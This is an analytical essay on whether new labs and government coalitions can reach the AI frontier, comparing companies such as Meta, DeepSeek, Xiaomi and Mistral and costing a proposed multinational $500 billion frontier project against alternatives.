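Meta had years of experience with language models and one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The model disappointed many developers, and Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning the largest version, Behemoth. Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the company's AI division. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new group. It then began an expensive campaign to hire researchers from rivals.

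Meta began its overhaul in August 2025, according to its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). The first new model, Muse Spark, came out eight months later, in April 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis gave its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, a score of 51, eight points below GPT-5.6 Sol (*Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

In early September, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 48 on v4.3 of the index, five points behind the leaders. Five weeks later, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the same version, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Meta had cut the gap from five points to two while the top score rose by five.

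Few people expected this. Second Thoughts had blamed Meta's earlier failures on dysfunction and changes of leadership, and wrote in spring 2026 that there was no obvious reason to believe the company would ever produce a cutting-edge general-purpose model. If that diagnosis was correct, Meta had lacked a team that could use its chips well, and it needed 14 months to assemble one and get results. But Meta also got more compute in the meantime, so the effect of the new team can't be separated from the effect of the extra compute. It trained both Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a new data centre of about a gigawatt.

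Meta's 14 months help check the optimistic schedule for a newcomer, which allowed 22 months from decision to release. Meta didn't have to wait for its first chips, and it already had thousands of engineers and several generations of Llama. A government that starts without any of these is unlikely to be faster than Meta, however much it spends.

### DeepSeek and the price of R1

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in July 2023, and 18 months later DeepSeek released R1. According to 80,000 Hours, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, partly because DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for about $6 million.

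The $5.6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.79 million chip-hours used in training by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It stated that the figure excludes the cost of earlier research and failed experiments. The figure also excludes salaries. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost to be overstated.

The figure still implies that training took less than two months on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. In Epoch's list of lead times, a cluster of that size is in the class that anyone can rent with almost no wait. Any European government could have afforded the chips for a copy of V3 in January 2025, but none had people who knew what to run on them. DeepSeek had such people, and High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 AI chips for its own research before the American export controls began.

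A training run as small as the one for DeepSeek's R1 no longer gets a company near the frontier. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released six months after R1, took over a hundred times as many operations to train. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

DeepSeek took 15 months to follow R1 with V4. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026) gave V4 Pro a score of 52, eight points behind GPT-5.5 and two behind the best open-weight models. DeepSeek no longer led even among Chinese labs. The 15-month gap is consistent with Liang's account of a chip shortage but doesn't prove it.

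### Customers who use up the chips

Other Chinese lab leaders have described the same shortage. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Zhipu's Tang Jie warned that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there that American labs could devote a great deal of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less.

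Lab leaders who ask for more chips have an obvious interest in describing a shortage. Tang, however, made his remark in the same week that Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong, when he had good reason to sound confident. (By June, when he replied to Musk's forecast, he was more optimistic.)

Anthropic ran out of chips for the same reason as Alibaba. It had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but by May it was on course for closer to 80-fold, according to The Decoder. Anthropic could rent a finished 300-megawatt data centre from a competitor, while Chinese labs have to use more awkward solutions. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards made for gaming and design, which fall just under the limits in the export rules. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their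 training data in suitcases, each with 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

Chinese labs also have less money for chips. The six leading labs together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Lifting the export controls alone would therefore not give them as much compute as their American rivals.

These labs resemble the skilled lab short of chips in the earlier example. Their skill is clearest in comparison with companies that have many chips. In July 2026, Kimi K3, by the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 57 on the index and came third. xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the same version of the index, although both companies had far more chips than Moonshot. Distillation may have helped Moonshot, as the White House alleges, but xAI and Meta could have learned from earlier leading models in other ways and had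 much more money to hire people.

### A newcomer and an early starter

Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, released its first MiMo language model in April 2025. A year later, MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54, tying Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for first place among open-weight models, six points behind GPT-5.5. Xiaomi's record is the best evidence that a company could enter this late, at least if it aims to stay some distance behind the frontier.

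Xiaomi had advantages that most entrants lack. It is large and profitable, and it could recruit from experienced Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, where Luo Fuli, who leads its MiMo team, had worked. It could also study the many models that its Chinese competitors publish. A European state project could download the same models, but it would have more difficulty finding people with that experience. Xiaomi entered before February 2026, when Curran's window closed, so its success is compatible with his claim that nobody can start now.

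Mistral began in April 2023, a month after xAI. Its founders had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta, so it started with more experience of language models than most entrants can expect. Mistral soon became known for efficient open models, but it never took the lead. In a snapshot from 2 November 2026 (Raschka, 2026), Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on version 5 of the index, less than half the leader's score.

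Comparing Mistral with xAI is about as close as this field gets to an experiment, because both started in the same spring with experienced researchers but Mistral had far less money. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, about a twenty-fifth of what Epoch estimates xAI's Memphis site has cost. xAI has come close to the frontier twice, which Mistral has never done. This suggests that compute made the difference in which company could compete at the top, though their aims also differed. Mistral sells mainly to businesses and governments that want control over their data and don't always need the best model.

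DeepSeek complicates that conclusion. It also had much less compute than xAI, and it did better than Mistral.

### The cases on one scale

The table shows where the companies stood on version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The announcement gives no total for xAI, Meta or Xiaomi, but it lists the highest-scoring models, so these companies' models scored no higher than those listed if Artificial Analysis tested them. Mistral's score is from Raschka's snapshot six days later.

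| Company | Began or restarted | Closest approach to the frontier | Score on v5 | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | August 2025 | joint second on v4.3, after 14 months | 50 or less | 8 or more |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 4 in first place, after 28 months | 50 or less | 8 or more |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1 close to o1, after 18 months | 32 | 26 |
| Xiaomi | first model in April 2025 | joint first among open-weight models, after 12 months | 32 or less | 26 or more |
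| Mistral | April 2023 | none | 26 | 32 |

The change of version alone moved some companies' scores by several points. Muse Wonder Full fell from 56 on v4.3 to 50 or less, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. For the first time, most of the index consists of tests with private questions or answers, so these changes fit the suspicion that followers tune their models to public benchmarks. However, the new version also gives more weight to scientific work, where open-weight models are particularly weak. The total scores are not enough to separate the two effects.

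Within weeks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place, and then Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In May, Second Thoughts had counted only five companies that could spend billions on a cutting-edge model, and judged that Google, Meta and xAI were getting little for their money. By November, each of the three had led the index or come within two points of the leader. A company with plenty of chips can evidently release a disappointing model, change its staff or methods, and try again more times than Mistral or DeepSeek could.

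Chips made these comebacks possible but didn't determine when they happened. xAI and Meta had enormous clusters during the months when their models were poor, and both companies' models improved with new data, methods or people. This is what we would expect if compute limits which companies can reach the frontier, while time and skill limit how soon they get there.

### Companies that dropped out

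A ranking of current models includes only companies that are still releasing them, so it makes catching up look easier than it is. Inflection AI had a good start by the standards of its time. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s and announced in March 2024 that its newest model was close to GPT-4. But it didn't have enough customers to pay for the next model, and later that month Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

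Thinking Machines Lab is a more recent case. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded it in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion within half a year. According to PYMNTS, the company released a lower-cost model in November 2026, but such a model is weak evidence of how close the company could come to the frontier if it tried.

The survivors also started when entry was cheaper. The first phase of Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, was among the largest clusters in the world in 2024. An entrant that built the same cluster now would have one seventeenth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. xAI's 28 months are therefore a poor forecast for a project that starts in 2027 with xAI's 2023 budget. A project with the budget of a frontier lab today would wait longer for power and chips than xAI did.

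### Rank and usefulness

A high score doesn't always mean a model is useful. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Arena that it had tuned to please human voters. That version ranked second, but the one Meta released to the public did much worse.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example at the frontier. It matches Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, but Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most of the feedback was negative because the model often misunderstands what its user wants. The media company Every tested it on the daily work of a 30-person team, and nobody who tried it made it their main model again. But several mathematicians and programmers with very hard problems were delighted with it.

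Followers can look much better or much worse depending on the measure. On Arena, people choose between two anonymous answers. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 1,525 points and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro 26th with 1,480 in the week to 18 October. That 45-point difference means voters would prefer Gemini only about 56% of the time. For everyday questions, Xiaomi's model is apparently almost as good as the best one. But Arena probably can't distinguish the strongest models well, since Claude Opus 4.6, from February, tied for third place with the much more capable Fable 5.

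Models with similar scores can differ greatly in how much programmers use them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on the index in April 2026. Second Thoughts cites an informal survey of preferred AI coding tools from around that time, in which fewer than 1% of respondents chose Gemini. Several engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them give up Claude.

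## Assessing a proposed frontier project: a worked example

A group of governments would begin with little more than money, whereas every company that came close to the frontier began with an advantage such as experienced researchers, a profitable business or a stock of chips. In June 2026 Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sketched a government-led project of this kind in *The Moonshot*, with a budget and schedule detailed enough to test.

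### The order that prompted it

American restrictions on the best models had begun before June. According to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the first list of organisations allowed to use Mythos, in April, included none outside the United States, and the US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to extend it. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. An executive order then gave the government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their release.

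The June order against Fable 5 relied on export-control powers, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but Leicht points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Americans lost the model too. He thinks the government was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice. His interviewer recalls a Wired report that the government was also motivated by Anthropic having given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration accused of having ties to China. If Leicht is right, the rest of the world lost Fable as a side effect of a domestic dispute, and no offer from allies would have prevented it.

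Leicht's case for the project is that if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage, and the United States can't be relied on to share them, a country that wants to be secure has to own one. He doesn't recommend the project yet. He would first try to negotiate access to American models, and he expects no treasury would agree to pay its share. He presents the essay as both a plan and a demonstration of why the plan would never work.

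### The budget

Leicht expects the coalition to start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would welcome Britain, Japan and South Korea but thinks they would rather rely on their own relations with Washington. Governments would provide most of the money and own the company, which would copy the structure of today's frontier labs. He warns that he is not an expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers could be off by a lot.

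| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips in the project's own data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers until those open | $25 billion |
| Grid improvements and power plants | $10 billion |
| Electricity | $3 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
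| Payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

The first four lines, for compute and power, make up about 65% of the total. The clusters would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. At the midpoints of the cost and power ranges, they would cost about $52 billion per gigawatt, almost a fifth more than Epoch AI estimates for American campuses. Leicht deliberately includes a premium because an inexperienced buyer would have to pay extra for construction expertise and for chips that others have already ordered.

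Some of the smaller numbers don't work out. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but over four years they would cost at most $4.8 billion. The $3 billion for electricity would pay for about one year at full power, at some $60 per megawatt-hour. Neither problem matters much to the total. Tripling the electricity budget would add just over 1%, while a 30% overrun on the clusters would exceed the entire staff budget.

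Staff would still be expensive. Seven founders would get packages averaging more than $350 million, and 3,000 technical employees would cost about $3.3 million each per year. The project would have to pay in cash what American labs pay partly in shares, and compensate recruits for the shares they give up by leaving their current employers. Leicht expects that compensation to cost at least $10 billion. The $80 billion political budget would go to cheaper electricity, payments to regions that host data centres, and compensation for people who lose out.

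### What six months of delay would cost

In an interview, Leicht said that a project that needed $500 billion in June would need "at least $100 billion" more if governments took six months to approve it. By the time they had agreed on $600 billion, he added, it would need something like a trillion. These figures were his judgement, and he gave no calculation for them.

A six-month delay that adds $100 billion costs about $17 billion a month. The project would cost about $10 billion a month on average. Each month spent waiting for approval would therefore add 1.6 times the cost of an average month of work.

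Leicht's guess of $100 billion seems plausible, because it falls between two estimates of how much a six-month delay would add to the cost of the clusters. If the leaders' compute doubles every year, a project that starts six months later needs 1.41 times as much compute to keep up with them. By then a dollar buys about 1.16 times as much hardware, at the rate Epoch AI assumes, so the clusters cost 1.22 times as much, or roughly $60 billion more. If the leaders' compute triples every year instead, the increase is about $140 billion.

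In this calculation, delay raises costs only because the project has to buy more chips to match a leader that keeps growing. Leicht gives broader reasons against delay. He expects the remaining chips to be harder to get, the labs to be less willing to sell good coding agents as they pull ahead, and Washington to be more alert to the project. Money may not solve the last two problems at all.

### Can it reach the frontier in two years?

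Leicht expects the project to produce a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first clusters opening. If things go well, it might deploy a frontier model about two years after the project launches.

If the frontier keeps its measured pace, it will have gained 28 to 30 points on Epoch's index by then, so a project that only matched Fable 5 would be two years behind. Leicht's argument for the project also assumes that the United States will withhold its strongest models, so the project has to match those, not just the best model on sale, without being able to test them.

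The critical path is a little too long for the schedule. In the interview, Leicht gives 18 to 24 months as a realistic time to build a big data centre. If the main training run then takes four months, and post-training and release take another three, the model comes out 25 to 31 months after launch. He cites the gas terminals that Germany completed within ten months in 2022 as evidence that governments can build quickly in a crisis. That is a fair point about permits and construction, but this project would also have to compete for three million scarce chips.

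Rented compute could save some time. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus cluster, so the project's $25 billion would rent a similar cluster for 20 months, if one were available. The researchers would have roughly the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, less than a fifth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. They could gain experience and train respectable models with it, but probably not a frontier model in 2028.

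Most shortcuts work best at the start, so starting early has a value that more chips can't replace later. Newly hired researchers bring their former employers' methods, which Leicht calls "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", but new hires will know less as the labs separate their teams. An American lab might sell the project coding agents, but only until it takes the project seriously. The project can distill only models it can use. Buying companies such as Mistral and Cohere would add experienced people but no frontier model.

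The last step is to convert the remaining compute deficit into months. Judging by its power use, the full fleet would be about three and a half times as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025. Suppose half of it is running in June 2028, two years after a launch in June 2026. Suppose also that the leading lab starts from OpenAI's total and uses half its chips to serve customers, which the project doesn't need to do at first. The result depends on how fast the leader grows:

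| Leader's compute each year | Project's deficit in research compute | Lag if methods spread at once | Lag if methods arrive one lag late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.6-fold | 3 months | 8 months |
| Triples | 4.5-fold | 8 months | 16 months |

The table assumes that a new team uses its chips as well as the leader does, which is optimistic. On that assumption, parity in two years looks unlikely, but a lag of less than a year looks possible. Such a lag would be a remarkable result for a new lab, although it would be a failure by Leicht's standard.

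The project would also find it hard to stay close. All its chips would be running by June 2030. But if the leader's compute had doubled every year, the project's compute deficit would have grown to 3.2-fold and its lag from three months to eight. Leicht seems aware of this, since he says a frontier system "helps for about three months". American labs pay for their next models with revenue from the current ones. The project would need customers too, or more money from the treasuries after the fourth year.

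### Changing three assumptions

To find the binding constraint, we can again compare giving the project ten times the compute today with freezing the frontier for twelve months. Ten times what the project could rent at the start is about 3 million H100 equivalents, so the extra compute would be like having half its planned fleet on the day of the launch.

The next table assumes that the leader's compute doubles each year and that methods spread immediately. The project's researchers are ready at month 15 and its own clusters at month 24, as in the optimistic schedule for a newcomer. "Level" means that the project has at least as much effective compute as the leader.

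| Case | No remedy | Half the chips at launch | Frontier frozen for a year | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 3 months behind at month 31 | level at month 22 | level at month 31 | compute |
| Chip exports refused | 19 months behind at month 31 | level at month 22, then falling back | 14 months behind at month 31 | compute |
| Coding agents withheld | at least 3 months behind at month 31 | about 3 months behind at month 30 | level at month 31 | time |
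| Frontier at half speed for two years | level at month 31 | level at month 22 | level at month 31 | compute |

In the planned case, the researchers are ready nine months before the clusters, so the project is short of compute even though it has the money to buy it. This result depends on how quickly a new team can learn. If the researchers also need 24 months, getting chips early would not make the model ready any sooner, and freezing the frontier helps more. If the leader's compute triples each year, neither remedy lets the project catch up completely. Early chips would bring it within four months of the frontier at month 22, and the freeze would bring it within two months at month 31.

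A US refusal to export chips would do the project the most damage. The table assumes that the project could still rent 300,000 H100 equivalents, but the United States could restrict rentals too. In response, Leicht proposes threatening to withhold things the American chip industry needs, such as the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. He hopes that Nvidia, which wants many customers, would then lobby for the project.

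The threat would take effect more slowly than a refusal to sell chips, which would stop the project's data centres immediately. A plant that doesn't get new lithography machines can go on making chips with its old ones. Withholding memory would take effect sooner, but that requires South Korea, which Leicht expects to stay out. Nvidia might still give in before any shortage begins, because investors would see it coming. Leicht admits that the coalition would be using some of its best leverage for this one purpose, and could no longer use it to bargain for access to American models.

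**Coding agents.** METR's figures imply that AI alone made Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast. Without that help, the project's twelve months of experiments would take about 20 months, and the researchers would be ready at month 23. Early chips would then bring the first model forward by only a month. If the data centre were ready at month 18, it would be partly idle for five months. In the planned case, part of the research delay would be hidden because the researchers would have been waiting for chips anyway.

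Total exclusion is unlikely, since the project could build on Chinese open-weight models. Leicht considers this a harder route, but it would shorten the delay. In the interview, he imagines an American lab selling Europeans 3,000 subscriptions for a billion euros because it doesn't expect them to succeed.

If the leaders progressed at half speed for two years, the project's first major model could match theirs without further help. A longer slowdown wouldn't make that model arrive any sooner, but getting chips earlier would. A slower frontier therefore makes compute the clearer constraint, because the project loses less by being late.

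### Pooling what countries already have

The coalition might not need to spend so much. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concludes that countries outside the United States and China could probably produce frontier models within a few years if they combined their existing, planned and easily available compute. This would include public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, with 24,000 chips, and five EU "gigafactories" expected to have more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

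Pooling makes economic sense because the cost of training doesn't depend on how many people use the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Several countries can share the cost of writing, and each can then print as many copies as it needs.

The gigafactories would give a joint project about 500,000 chips, a sixth of the number in Leicht's plan. If the chips were comparable and used for nothing else, the project would be nearly 11 months behind in June 2028, on the same assumptions that put Leicht's project three months behind. Pooled compute could still be enough for a strong model, as the blueprint claims, but the blueprint also says that keeping up with a moving frontier would probably take much more investment.

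It also underestimated the cost of the frontier. Extending past trends, it projected that the leading computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. By September 2026, xAI's Memphis site had cost an estimated $48.7 billion. That site contains more than one cluster, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is very large. Abecassis and colleagues had warned that the projections were unreliable, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive expected much more expensive training runs.

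The blueprint is more optimistic about talent. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes Europeans and Canadians who work for American labs, whom the project would have to persuade to leave. Citations also don't show who can run a large training project today.

Both plans depend on American chips, which the blueprint acknowledges in a note. Abecassis and colleagues think even a project that fell short would attract researchers, collect useful data and leave countries with infrastructure they need anyway. But Leicht thinks a smaller project that never reaches the frontier doesn't solve the problem that justified it.

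### Staying one or two steps behind

In Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo propose a shared open-weight model that stays one or two steps behind the frontier, an idea Leicht rejects. Writing before the June order, they don't think a coalition could reach the frontier, since Meta and xAI were struggling to do so with far more money, but they think it could afford a follower model. Private investors put $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, yet Chinese labs stayed within months of the frontier.

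Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most organisations would gain little from the newest model. A tax authority, for example, can already use AI to find suspicious returns, but it must justify every adverse decision and defend it on appeal, which slows it down. The shared model would mainly be insurance in case the United States rations access or one company locks in its customers. Competition from open models also limits prices. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that a million output tokens cost $1.15 with MiniMax M2.5 and $25 with Claude Opus 4.6.

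One commenter, who co-wrote a proposal for a "CERN for AI", no longer supports a public attempt to reach the frontier but doubts that open models are a safe alternative. Citing a US government evaluation, the commenter argues that the best Chinese open models are falling further behind. Another commenter asks why Europe should pay to enter a market in which the authors expect little profit. The insurance argument answers the objection about profit, since people don't buy insurance to make money. The objection about open models is harder to answer, because the insurance is worth less if the follower can't keep up.

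In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht distinguishes a follower that copies the leaders from one that does all its own work but is slower. The copier needs to see the frontier. He says the independent follower spends almost as much as a leader and never has the best product, but he exaggerates the spending. If the frontier's effective compute grows sixfold a year, as in the doubling case above, a lab four months behind needs 55% of the leader's compute, and one twelve months behind needs 17%. On Leicht's budget, a four-month lag would save roughly $130 billion on clusters alone.

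He also doubts that the US government would tolerate an allied follower that published its models. American security agencies would have only a few months to prepare before terrorists and hostile states had the same capabilities, and American companies would have only the same few months to sell their best models without cheap competition.

His main argument against a follower is that it is too weak if the United States withholds its best models and unnecessary if it sells them. But a government choosing today doesn't know which the United States will do, and that can change within weeks, as it did in June. A follower doesn't have to match the best models to be useful. In the June cut-off, a country with a model six months behind would have lost six months of capability, while a country with no alternative would have lost whatever it had built on Fable.

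### Offering data centres for access

A cheaper approach is to make the American labs want to keep their foreign customers. Leicht proposes that countries build data centres for the labs quickly, within one to two years per gigawatt, in return for access to any model sold in the United States. He prefers contracts with companies to treaties with Washington, because a company with a large investment abroad has a reason to lobby against restrictions. A British technology agreement with the US government ran into trouble when American negotiators brought up food standards. Such a contract would not have preserved access to Fable in June, because Americans had lost access too.

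Europe 2031, a fictional scenario published in June 2026 by a group of investors, AI researchers and policy analysts, makes a similar proposal on a much larger scale. It ends with Washington trying to seize ASML and Europe left with three bad choices. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* that the American order came within days of its publication, although the scenario had placed such a restriction in 2029. Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote the scenario, had also worked on the Oxford Martin blueprint.

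The scenario recommends that Europe host 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, largely in partnership with American cloud companies, and obtain guaranteed access to frontier models in return. Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, calculates that Europe would need 55 gigawatts for this, compared with about two today, and that the compute would use more electricity each year than all of Germany did in 2024. The 55 gigawatts is ten times the power that Leicht's project needs. At Epoch's price per gigawatt, it would cost public and private investors about $2.4 trillion.

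It is not clear whether Europe would also build a frontier model. Kaltheuner reads the scenario as giving up that ambition, but The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* points to the scenario's answers to common questions, which state that Europe must compete at the frontier to make AI safer. The recommended data centres are mainly for running models, so in practice the plan would better protect Europe as a customer before it enabled Europe to compete.

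Kaltheuner's best objection comes from the scenario itself. In 2029 the United States runs short of compute and halves Europe's share by a routine executive decision. If Washington can do that in the story, a negotiated guarantee won't reliably stop it in reality. The scenario asks for 15% of the world's compute to be in Europe, often under American ownership. That is far less than the half that, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, would make a foreign government hesitate to restrict the continent. Researchers at a conference in Leuven also thought the plan would work against Europe's real sources of leverage.

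She would rather governments reduce their dependence than spend money increasing it. Europe could train smaller models, adapt open-weight ones, and use public purchasing to create demand for its own cloud companies. She doesn't endorse a particular path. Her case relies partly on Epoch's estimate that the gap behind the frontier had shrunk to three or four months. By November, a newer comparison put a leading Chinese open-weight model six to seven months behind, which weakens her argument but doesn't refute it.

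### The premise that divides them

Winter-Levy and colleagues describe four scenarios that can be used to compare these plans. The scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage, depend on how fast the frontier moves and how large the frontier premium is. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group has systems that others can't copy, and the US government has both the power and a reason to restrict them.

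Leicht designed his project for something like that world, where a frontier model is most valuable and hardest to build. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that in such a world, some countries would do better to control an essential part of the AI supply chain, which they think gives a country useful leverage in almost every future. A country that uses that leverage to protect Leicht's project gives up a fairly safe strategy for a risky one.

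| Proposal | Does a lag of some months matter? | How to deal with American control |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht's project | yes, decisively | build a frontier model, using American chips |
| Oxford Martin blueprint | yes, but coming close still has value | pool compute, using American chips |
| Garicano and Saa-Requejo | little, for most work | keep an open model in reserve |
| Europe 2031 | yes, decisively | host enough compute to bargain |
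| Kaltheuner | unproven | reduce dependence and support alternatives |

*Europe 2031* and Garicano and Saa-Requejo disagree more about how much a country would lose by using a somewhat older model than about whether the United States can cut others off. *Europe 2031* predicts that AI will have an impact at least as large as the industrial revolution's, but within years, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. If so, even a short lag could compound into a lasting disadvantage. But if Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right, courts, hospitals and tax offices will take years to change their procedures whichever model they use.

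The answer probably differs by use. A tax office has a fixed standard that a follower's model can meet once and for all, but a model used for cyber defence has to be good enough to stop whatever model the attacker has. Governments could measure the premium by giving their agencies' real tasks to the best model they can buy and to the best open-weight model. If only a few security agencies clearly need the better model, securing access for them would be a much smaller task than building a frontier lab for a whole coalition. If much of the economy needs it, $500 billion is easier to justify, but the project still needs US permission to buy the chips.
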